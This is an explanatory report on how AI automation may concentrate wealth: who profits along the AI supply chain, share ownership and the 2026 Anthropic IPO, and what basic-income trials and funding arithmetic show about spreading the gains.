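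In the bad scenario, AI displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to retrain and quickly makes old equipment obsolete. Output falls by 22 per cent, the capital stock by 20 per cent and consumption by 51 per cent. Firms still automate because each saves on wages. In the good scenario, AI is more productive, displaces fewer workers and makes less equipment obsolete. Output rises by 44 per cent, the capital stock by 63 per cent and consumption by 18 per cent.

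Even in the good scenario, low-skilled people with little wealth consume about 17 per cent less than they would without automation. They lose wages and own too little capital to share in the profits.

It also matters how widely people within a country own capital. In the bad scenario, Bayraktar raised the share of automation profits that goes to domestic owners from zero to 60 per cent. Total consumption rose by only 1.5 per cent, because the change affects who receives the profits but not the technology that firms use. The change also did little to protect low-skilled households with few savings, because they own little capital. Retraining had a much larger effect, with consumption nearly doubling when he assumed that AI helped people move into skilled work and kept the amount of automation the same.

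Bayraktar chose most of the figures for retraining and obsolescence himself, so his scenarios show which assumptions matter but aren't forecasts. He places the present American economy close to the boundary between the good and bad scenarios, slightly on the bad side. That result is weak because it depends on two assumed figures for how AI changes workers' income, and a small change to either would reverse it.

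### Which signs would appear first?

Automation concentrates wealth if machines replace workers easily, additional machines stay profitable, and the people who own them save more or earn higher returns than others. Governments must also protect the owners' property and leave them most of their gains. Some of these conditions should be visible well before full automation:

- **Spending on AI as it gets cheaper.** If the elasticity is above 1, a fall in the price of AI raises its share of firms' costs, because they buy so much more of it. Below 1, its share falls. Company accounts could show this before the national labour share changes much.
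- **Returns during an investment boom.** If heavy investment in data centres drives down profits on each additional one, customers and workers will get more of the gains. If returns stay high, owners will. High returns can also come from market power, but companies that use it to restrict output usually invest less.
- **Pay and productivity.** In the first quarter of 2026, American productivity was 2.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, while real hourly pay fell slightly over the quarter, according to figures Bayraktar cites. One quarter proves little, but several years of this pattern would suggest that workers are missing out on the gains.
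- **Customers' choices between humans and machines.** Driverless taxis already offer a test. If passengers choose them at the same price as a taxi with a driver, the human touch is worth little in that market.
- **Ownership.** Surveys and tax records already show who owns companies, and whether the owners' share is growing.

It will take much longer to find out whether capital can grow without limit and whether property rights would survive full automation. If Trammell and Patel are right, the people who own the most capital when full automation arrives will keep their lead, so waiting for proof would make it harder to spread ownership.

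## Who is capturing the gains from AI?

Company accounts and ownership records show who has gained the most from AI so far. Money that a business spends on AI can pass through several companies. An application firm sells software built on someone else's model and pays the model's developer. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips, electricity and land. In the autumn of 2026 the largest chipmaker was making very large profits, while the two leading independent model developers were losing money. Users were also gaining, but company accounts don't record their gains.

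### Following a dollar through the chain

The table gives results for July to September 2026, or to 25 October for Nvidia.

| Company | Role | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |
| OpenAI | Model developer | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109 cents |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39 cents |
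| Microsoft Azure | Cloud | $33.2 billion | Not published | – |
| Google Cloud | Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36 cents |
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67 cents |

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). If all 58 cents go to a cloud company with Amazon's average margin, that company keeps 22 cents as profit and spends 36. If 20 of those 36 cents buy Nvidia chips, Nvidia keeps about 13 cents as profit. Anthropic itself loses 3 cents. The 20 cents is an assumption, and Google and Amazon keep part of the chip profit because Anthropic also uses chips they designed.

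### Application firms and model developers

Most application firms are private and don't publish their profits. *The State of AI 2025*, a report by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners, found that the fastest-growing AI start-ups it studied kept about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of providing their service. A slower-growing group kept about 60 cents, and established software companies often keep 75 or more. An application firm can protect its margin by switching between models, or by making its product so much a part of customers' routines that leaving is inconvenient. But its supplier can become its competitor, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they began selling their own coding assistants.

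Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in one quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the change to a loss mainly to computing capacity that the company bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A programme that matches employees' donations added $2 billion in non-cash costs. Excluding the donations and pay in shares, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents the quarter before.

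Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, money that stayed with its customers. The company hopes to lower its costs with long-term contracts, and has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic will owe these sums even if AI prices keep falling.

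OpenAI is much further from making a profit. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 the previous quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares.

Open-weight models put pressure on both companies' prices, because anyone can download such a model and run it on rented computers. Suppose an open model does a job for $2 of computing. The developer of a closed model that does it slightly better can charge at most $2 plus what the improvement is worth to the customer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Developers of closed models therefore have only a short time to charge for each advance.

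Closed models also compete with each other. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years and expects most companies to use several. He has an interest in that outcome because Amazon rents out many developers' models. A developer could escape this competition if its model became so much better that customers had no real substitute.

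### Cloud companies and Nvidia

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 61 per cent of the cloud market, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026). Customers already keep their data with these companies and find it expensive to move, which protects the companies' profit margins. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they can gain from its success as investors as well as cloud providers.

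Their profits look less secure given how much cash they spend. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the 12 months to September (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

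Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect it to last. A company that spends $60 billion on servers records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $20 billion if it expects three. Today's cloud profits will turn out to have been overstated if better chips make the current ones obsolete sooner than the companies assume.

Nvidia is paid up front. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Programmers have used its software for nearly 20 years, and switching to rival chips often means rewriting their code. Nvidia also reserves scarce manufacturing capacity in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

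Nvidia's main customers are also trying to replace its chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Amazon intends to sell its chips for use outside its data centres by the end of 2027. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter, which is still very high for a manufacturer.

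Nvidia's operating profit was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of that profit comes from cloud companies buying chips for demand they expect later, paying with borrowed money and profits from older businesses such as advertising. If users never pay enough to justify the data centres, wealth will have moved from cloud companies' shareholders to Nvidia's.

### Energy and land

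Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running an AI chip. A chip that costs $40,000 and lasts five years loses $8,000 of value a year. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs constantly, it uses about $980 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

But owners of power stations can gain a lot, because data centres push up the price that everyone pays. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions to set what power stations are paid for being available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and reached $333 in the December 2025 auction. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to data centres.

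Part of that money is economic rent, because the owner of an old power station earns more for running it just as before. Households pay some of it through their electricity bills, whether or not they use AI. New power stations would reduce the rent but take years to build. Owners of land near a good grid connection gain in the same way, until developers find a cheaper site elsewhere.

### What users gain

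Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Suppose three people value a chatbot at $100, $40 and $10 a month. At a price of $20, the first two subscribe. The company takes in $40 and the users' surplus is $80 + $20 = $100. If competition cuts the price to $5, all three subscribe. Revenue falls to $15, but the surplus rises to $135. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay, so it can fall when users become better off.

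Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this surplus for generative AI in a Wall Street Journal article in August 2025. They offered a sample of Americans a choice between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for money, and varied the amount. The average user wanted $98. With 82 million users:

$98 × 12 months × 82 million = about $96 billion a year

Their figure for 2024 was $97 billion, compared with roughly $7 billion of American revenue for the leading AI companies. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

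This method may overstate consumers' gains, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also leaves out what businesses gain. And consumer surplus isn't income, so a translator who gets $98 a month of value from a chatbot but loses $2,000 a month in work is worse off.

### Will innovators keep only a small share?

Judging by history, users get most of the benefit from new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity with profits and prices in American businesses between 1948 and 2001, and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gains. When a new technique cuts a firm's costs, the firm keeps the gain only as long as its price falls by less than its costs. Competitors soon copied the new techniques, and prices fell.

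AI could differ in ways that let developers keep more of the gains. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and customers can't take apart a model that runs only on its owner's computers. Developers can charge by the task, which lets them collect more from customers who gain more. A developer might also use its best model privately to build the next one and stay ahead. But open-weight models are close behind the leading ones, and Anthropic's discounts show that customers can already bargain.

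Nvidia's profits don't yet fit the historical pattern. At the latest quarterly rate it earns $261 billion a year. If that were 2.2 per cent of the gains from its chips, the gains would be nearly $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output. Nobody has found benefits on that scale. Either Nvidia's profits will fall, or the benefits will arrive later, or innovators will keep a larger share this time. (The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus measured gains over many years and counted only profits above the normal return on capital.)

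Innovators can make huge fortunes even if they keep only a small share of the benefits. If AI eventually produced benefits of $10 trillion a year, innovators who kept 2.2 per cent would earn $220 billion a year, and their companies would be worth $4.4 trillion at 20 times profits. So users could receive nearly all the gains in living standards while the new wealth went to a few shareholders.

### Productivity in national data

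In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent when the stock market boom is included. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Building data centres adds little to American GDP because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $70 billion of that pays for foreign equipment, the project itself adds $30 billion to GDP. Construction also raises output whether or not the finished data centre proves useful. A productivity gain, by contrast, means workers produce more per hour, and it should last after construction ends.

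Large gains may take longer. The historian Paul David found that American factories needed about four decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to change their buildings and reorganise work. But no large increase in national income has been measured yet, so the profits of 2026 are not a share of one.

### Who owns the companies?

The Federal Reserve estimates how American households divide the shares and mutual funds they own. In 2025 the proportions were roughly:

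| Households | Proportion of shares and funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 12% |
| Poorer half | 1% |

If these holdings rise in value by $1 trillion and every portfolio grows at the same rate, the average household in the top 1 per cent gains about $370,000, and the average household in the poorer half gains about $150. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pension plans separately, and middle-income families own a larger share of those, so the true division is somewhat less unequal.

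American shareholdings have a Gini coefficient of well over 0.9, according to Trammell and Patel, compared with 0.75 for all wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. In 2022, 42 per cent of households owned no stock, even through a pension plan. About a quarter of Americans had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

Private firms, most of which are closed to small investors, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel. The share has risen partly because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, and publishing the details would help competitors. Large investors can pay for their own investigation, so they are willing to offer more than the public would.

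Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November 2026 shows how much of a company's growth can happen before the public can buy shares. The venture fund Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, 16 times as much, Fortune reported. Anthropic offered the public 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the first day, investors who got shares at that price were up 17 per cent, while those who bought at $111.50 when trading opened were down 13 per cent.

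At the closing price of $97.17, ABC News valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. (The figure in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) is lower at nearly the same price, probably because it excludes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later.) On that count, the offering was about 5 per cent of the company. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to a fifth of the offered shares were set aside for small investors. That is at most about 1 per cent of Anthropic.

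Ordinary savers own parts of private AI companies indirectly. Someone with an index fund owns a little of Amazon and Google, which own part of Anthropic, and a little of Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent, though new investors have since reduced both stakes. Savers' gains from these indirect holdings are divided as unequally as their other shares.

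### The largest AI fortunes

The figure for Musk comes from Rogelberg, and the others are from the annual list that Forbes published in March 2026.

| Person | Main holding | Fortune | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | More than $1.1 trillion | 12 June 2026 |
| Larry Page | Alphabet (Google) | $257 billion | March 2026 |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet (Google) | $237 billion | March 2026 |
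| Larry Ellison | Oracle | $190 billion | March 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $154 billion | March 2026 |

Musk's fortune grew by about $180 billion on the day SpaceX went public. The typical American family had about $193,000 of wealth in 2022, so his total fortune equalled the wealth of 5.7 million such families. AI created only part of these fortunes. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI but also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and Page and Brin were already extremely rich from search advertising. Huang's wealth depends much more directly on AI.

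### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In October, investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off. Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent after its results on 29 October, despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent to 24,315 on 5 November. That left it about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors also worried about how companies were financing AI and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

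Chip shares fell further, with the PHLX index of chip companies losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq was at 24,187 on 4 December after another drop, Xinhua reported. Nvidia, which had passed $5 trillion in October 2025, was worth $3.6 trillion when Anthropic floated.

These losses are on paper until someone sells. If chip shares fall by a quarter, a founder who holds $100 billion of them is left with $75 billion, but still owns the same number of shares, casts the same votes and receives the same part of any dividend. Ellison's fortune had already fallen by more than that. It briefly reached $393 billion in September 2025 and had halved by the following March, but he did not lose control of a comparable part of Oracle.

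Wealth statistics can show a more equal country after a stock market crash. Suppose one man has $80 of shares and a $20 house, and his neighbour has only a $20 house. The man owns 83 per cent of their combined wealth. If the shares lose a quarter of their value, he owns 80 per cent, though he still has all the shares and his neighbour is no richer.

Ownership spreads only if people with few shares acquire more. A crash makes shares cheaper, but people who have lost their jobs or have debts to repay may need to sell, while those with spare cash can buy. When a company buys back its own shares, the shareholders who keep theirs also end up owning a larger part of it. Nvidia's board has authorised it to spend another $227 billion on buybacks, which would have bought 4.5 per cent of the company at a value of $5 trillion and would buy 6.3 per cent at $3.6 trillion.

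The crash could also hurt people who own no shares. Half of the boost to GDP that Furman estimated came from the stock market boom, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Some of that spending pays the wages of waiters and builders, and it may shrink if share prices stay low.

### Gains between countries

American companies dominate AI models and cloud computing, but a large part of their spending goes abroad. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, raised $26.5 billion in a July 2026 share offering, the largest after those of Anthropic and SpaceX.

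Countries can also gain as users or investors. A hospital in Kenya can run a Chinese open-weight model without paying its developer, though it still needs computers and electricity. Norway's state investment fund held about 1.3 per cent of Nvidia in mid-2025, so Norwegians gain from chips their country doesn't make.

Poor countries that own few shares and have little computing capacity gain from AI mainly as users. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, countries' relative incomes per person would roughly follow how much capital they already had. They allow for exceptions among countries rich in resources that an automated economy needs, and the Gulf states are already attracting American data centres.

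## What do experiments with unconditional cash show?

People who own few shares gain from AI mainly as users. A regular cash payment could also make them owners, but only if they could afford to save some of it. Several large experiments have recorded how people use such payments. For the distribution of wealth, how much of the money recipients still have at the end matters more than whether they work less, which is the focus of most public debate.

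### The OpenResearch study

Altman's basic income study was one of the most detailed trials of cash payments in the United States. The non-profit OpenResearch designed it and OpenAI partly funded it, according to Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*. The 3,000 participants, aged 21 to 40, lived in ten counties in Texas and nine in Illinois, including the Dallas and Chicago areas. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in the year before they joined.

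Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 participants to get $1,000 a month and 2,000 to get $50, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the money. The payments began in November 2020. The extra $950 a month came to $34,200 over three years and raised household income by about 40 per cent.

### Work and earnings

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) combined surveys with state employment records in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. In their January 2026 revision, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, though the true effect could plausibly be between about 1 and 7 points. Recipients also worked 1.3 hours a week less and earned about $1,800 (roughly 5 per cent) a year less.

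Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Excluding the payments, household income was about $3,200 a year lower than it would otherwise have been. The households received an extra $11,400 a year, so they were still about $8,200 better off. In a follow-up paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that recipients' partners were less likely to get a promotion or move to a better job, but other members of the household were more likely to take part in education or training.

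There was little sign that the cash let people hold out for better jobs, go back to college or start a business, as supporters of basic income hope it will. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer, compared with an average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better, and the data rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. They became more interested in starting businesses, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, though that could be chance.

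The fall in work is moderate, and Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients chose to work less, which suggests they value the time highly. The fall would also matter much less if, as forecast, machines did most of the work and the economy hardly depended on human labor.

Some campaigners say that cash increases employment. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws this conclusion from more than 40 American pilots, but its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies that didn't assign the money at random. Such evidence can mislead, as the OpenResearch surveys show. Employment in their comparison group rose from 59 per cent at the start to an average of 74 per cent during the study, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Anyone who had followed only the recipients would have seen a similar rise and might have attributed it to the cash.

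*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, covers 30 randomised trials that published results on employment. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one person in a trial with 100 recipients. Only four of the trials had 500 recipients or more. Most of the trials also paid much less than OpenResearch did, or paid for a shorter time.

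### Stress, health and children

The clearest benefits faded quickly. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and in families' ability to afford enough food during the first year. The improvement in mental health had gone by the second year, and by the end recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the comparison group. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern. People may have got used to the money. The extra cash may also have helped most in the first year because that was the worst of the pandemic.

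Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health didn't improve. Miller and colleagues can rule out even very small gains. But the participants were about 30 on average, and three years may be too short for better care to show up in the health of people that young.

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the money spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. Children's school results did not improve substantially, and the payments had no clear effect on marriage or divorce. Early analyses of American trials in the 1970s had suggested that cash breaks up marriages, but *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) describes a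 new analysis of old records that challenges the accepted view of those trials.

### Did the money become wealth?

Participants' median net worth at the start was about zero, and nearly four in ten had less than $100 in savings.

In Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, the estimates of how the payments changed recipients' finances are:

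| | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Savings and investments | +$1,000 |
| Homes, cars and other property | −$200 |
| Debt | +$1,800 |
| Net worth | −$1,000 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. But the data rule out an increase in net worth of more than about $5,600, so at most about a sixth of the $34,200 became wealth. In a later revision, Bartik and colleagues still estimated that the effect was near zero. Recipients were no more likely to own a home, and they bought hardly any extra cryptocurrency.

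Some recipients saved for a while. Recipients' net worth seems to have been about $1,000 higher than the comparison group's in the second year and $2,800 lower in the third, although both figures are imprecise. When researchers asked about the most they had held in savings at any point, recipients reported about $2,400 more than the comparison group. They may have built up savings and then spent them on emergencies, which is a benefit even though it leaves no lasting wealth.

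Most of the money went on everyday needs. Recipients reported spending roughly $300 a month more than the comparison group, including $67 on food, $52 on rent and $30 on car payments and insurance. Spending on alcohol, tobacco, drugs and gambling rose by only about $13. Gifts and loans to relatives, friends and charities rose by about a quarter, the largest percentage increase.

For each extra dollar they received, households reported spending 30 cents more and earned 28 cents less, and their net worth fell by 2 cents. That leaves 44 cents unexplained. The researchers think most of it is spending that people forgot to report, because American household surveys usually record only about three-quarters of what people spend.

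A standard economic model predicts instead that people who know a payment will stop after three years will save about 90 per cent of it to spend over the rest of their lives. That may be unrealistic for a parent who is behind on the rent. American shares rose by about 28 per cent during the same three years, so a family that already had $100,000 in an index fund gained about $28,000 without adding any money.

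A trial in Compton, California, had a somewhat different result. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, studied 695 households that received about $500 a month for two years. These households earned and spent less than the comparison group, and there were signs that they used the money to pay off debt. Paying off $1,000 of debt raises a family's net worth as much as saving $1,000 does, and it also ends the interest on that debt.

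### Trials in Germany, Kenya and Finland

Trials in other countries differed in whom they paid and how:

| Country | Recipients | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 122 people who lived alone, most of them in work | €1,200 a month | 3 years |
| Kenya | All adults in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years for the monthly payments |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month instead of a similar benefit | 2 years |

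**Germany.** The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid for the pilot with donations, and the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) helped evaluate it. Recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives. They also saved more than a third of the money. A third of €1,200 a month over three years is €14,400.

The Germans could probably save more than the Americans because they had fewer urgent needs. They had take-home incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month before the payments began, no partner or children to support at home, and public health insurance. In the OpenResearch study, 57 per cent of participants lived with children. The German group was small and drawn from volunteers, so its exact savings rate may not apply to other people.

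The charity GiveDirectly started a trial in Kenya in 2018. In 44 villages it promised every adult a monthly payment for 12 years, and in 80 villages it paid the same amount for two years. In another 71 it paid about $500 at once, roughly what the two-year group received in total. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared these villages with 100 that received nothing in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023).

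After about two years, people in the paid villages were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. Lump sums led to more new businesses and higher business income than two years of monthly payments, even though the totals were similar. Someone who receives a $500 grant can buy a $400 sewing machine that day, while someone who gets $22.50 a month would have to save every payment for 18 months.

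Recipients promised 12 years of payments also invested more than the two-year group. Many of them joined savings clubs, which turn small payments into large ones. If 20 members each put in $20 a month, a different member takes home $400 each month until everyone has had a turn. Someone with a guaranteed income for 12 years is a safer member than someone whose payments will soon stop.

The wider evidence from poorer countries is also encouraging. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reports an analysis of 72 cash programmes, which on average increased income, work, savings and total assets. *Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan et al., 2025) notes that regular payments tend to help people eat better, while larger, less frequent ones increase their net assets more.

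These results support giving people capital, or enough cash at once to buy some. But a few hundred dollars can buy a business asset in a Kenyan village, and only a few shares in a rich country. An American who received $12,000 at once might save more of it than one who received $1,000 a month, but the Kenyan trial doesn't show whether that would happen.

**Finland.** The Finnish government wanted to know whether unemployed people would take more jobs if they could keep their benefit while working. It chose 2,000 recipients of unemployment benefit at random and replaced the benefit with a basic income of about the same size for 2017 and 2018. *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), by Jouko Verho and colleagues, found no significant change in days worked during the first year, although the change made full-time work much more profitable. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than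 the comparison group, but that result is hard to interpret because the government had tightened the rules for everyone else.

Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, versus 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey. The trial provides little evidence about wealth because people who stayed unemployed received about as much as before and had no extra money to save.

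### Employment under Alaska's dividend

Alaska's oil dividend has no end date, though it isn't an experiment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied its effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, they combined data from other states in the mix that best matched Alaska before the payments began in 1982. They then compared Alaska with that mix until 2014.

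Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. A trial that pays one person in a thousand can't detect this effect on hiring. However, the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and OpenResearch paid that much every month or two. So Alaska is good evidence about a small universal payment but weak evidence about one that people could live on.

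### What the trials cannot show

Donors or existing government budgets funded the payments in these trials, so nobody in the trial areas paid higher taxes for them. If a country gave every adult $1,000 a month and funded it with a tax on wages, a worker who paid $1,000 more in tax each month would be no richer than before and would keep less of each extra dollar she earned. The trials measured only how people respond to receiving money, but the effects of a national scheme would also depend on how taxpayers respond to funding it.

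**Prices and wages.** OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients were scattered among millions of other people, so the payments gave landlords no reason to raise rents. If every tenant in a city with few empty flats received $1,000 a month, they would bid against each other, and part of the money would end up with landlords. If workers could afford to refuse unpleasant jobs, employers might also have to offer higher wages for those jobs.

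Dennis Egger and colleagues studied how cash grants affected prices in Kenya in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). GiveDirectly gave one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households. In the villages that received them, the grants were worth over 15 per cent of a year's output. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, and neighbours who got no grant also became better off. But workers and shops in these villages had time to spare, and traders could bring in more goods. The result may not apply to land in a crowded city, where the supply can't grow to meet demand.

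Most recipients knew when their money would stop. A permanent payment might lead people to save even less, since they wouldn't have to prepare for losing it, or to invest more, as the Kenyans promised 12 years of payments did. *UBI Piloters Network* (2026) describes the question of whether financial gains outlast the payments as "largely unanswered". OpenResearch kept surveying its participants until early 2026 to find out.

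Few recipients in the trials had lost their work to machines. In the OpenResearch study, 58 per cent had a job at the start, and the $1,000 monthly payment came on top of whatever they earned. The comparison group reported spending about $4,200 a month on average, more than four times the payment. A family that lost its wages and received only the payment would probably have to use up its savings and sell what it owned. The trials are therefore likely to overstate how much wealth people could build from a payment of this size if AI took their jobs.

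## How could a basic income be funded, and would it reduce inequality?

In most of the trials, the money came from outside the recipients' communities. A country that pays everyone has to raise the money from its own people, companies and assets, and who ends up richer or poorer depends on where the money comes from.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

OpenResearch's $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year. For every adult in the United States, the bill would be:

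$12,000 × 270 million = $3.24 trillion a year

The federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The payment would cost 60 per cent of federal revenue and about a tenth of GDP. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP* puts the 2025 deficit of $1.78 trillion at 5.9 per cent of GDP. That implies a GDP of about $30 trillion in 2025 and, after a year of growth and inflation, roughly $32 trillion in 2026.

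Cutting other spending would cover only part of the cost of a basic income. The government has to pay interest on the national debt, which came to $1.36 trillion. Social Security is larger, but if a $12,000 basic income replaced it, a pensioner who gets $24,000 a year from Social Security would lose half of that income.

The $3.24 trillion is a gross cost, because many people would pay for part or all of their own payment through higher taxes. Take the five people from the earlier Gini example, with incomes from $10,000 to $100,000. The government taxes all income at 20 per cent and shares the revenue equally:

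| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | +$6,000 | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | +$2,000 | $32,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | −$12,000 | $88,000 |

The gross cost is $40,000, but only $12,000 moves from one person to another. If the same proportion held in the United States, just under $1 trillion of the $3.24 trillion gross cost would move between people.

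The gross cost still matters because it determines tax rates. The person on $40,000 neither gains nor loses, but she now keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar she earns instead of the whole dollar.

### How a flat tax changes the Gini coefficient

In the table, every gap between two incomes shrinks by 20 per cent while the average stays at $40,000. The Gini coefficient therefore falls by 20 per cent too, from 0.50 to 0.40. The same holds for any flat tax on all income, at a rate t, that the government returns in equal payments:

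New Gini = (1 − t) × old Gini

American income before redistribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, so a 20 per cent tax would cut the coefficient to about 0.34. American income after depreciation is about $26.6 trillion, so a tax of about 12 per cent on all of it would fund the $12,000 payment and lower the coefficient to 0.37. Actual rates would have to be higher, because taxes miss some income, such as the rent that national accounts assume homeowners pay themselves, and because some people would work or invest less.

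The Gini coefficient for wealth would stay at 0.75 at first, because the same people would still own the assets. It could fall later if the rich had less to reinvest or if recipients saved some of their payments. In the OpenResearch trial, though, recipients added at most about a sixth of the money to their wealth.

The government could also borrow the money. Nobody would pay more tax at first, but future taxpayers would owe interest to the bondholders, many of whom are already well off.

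### Is a basic income neutral by itself?

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that a UBI alone neither raises nor lowers inequality, because an equal payment to everyone does not change the variance of incomes (the average squared distance from the mean).

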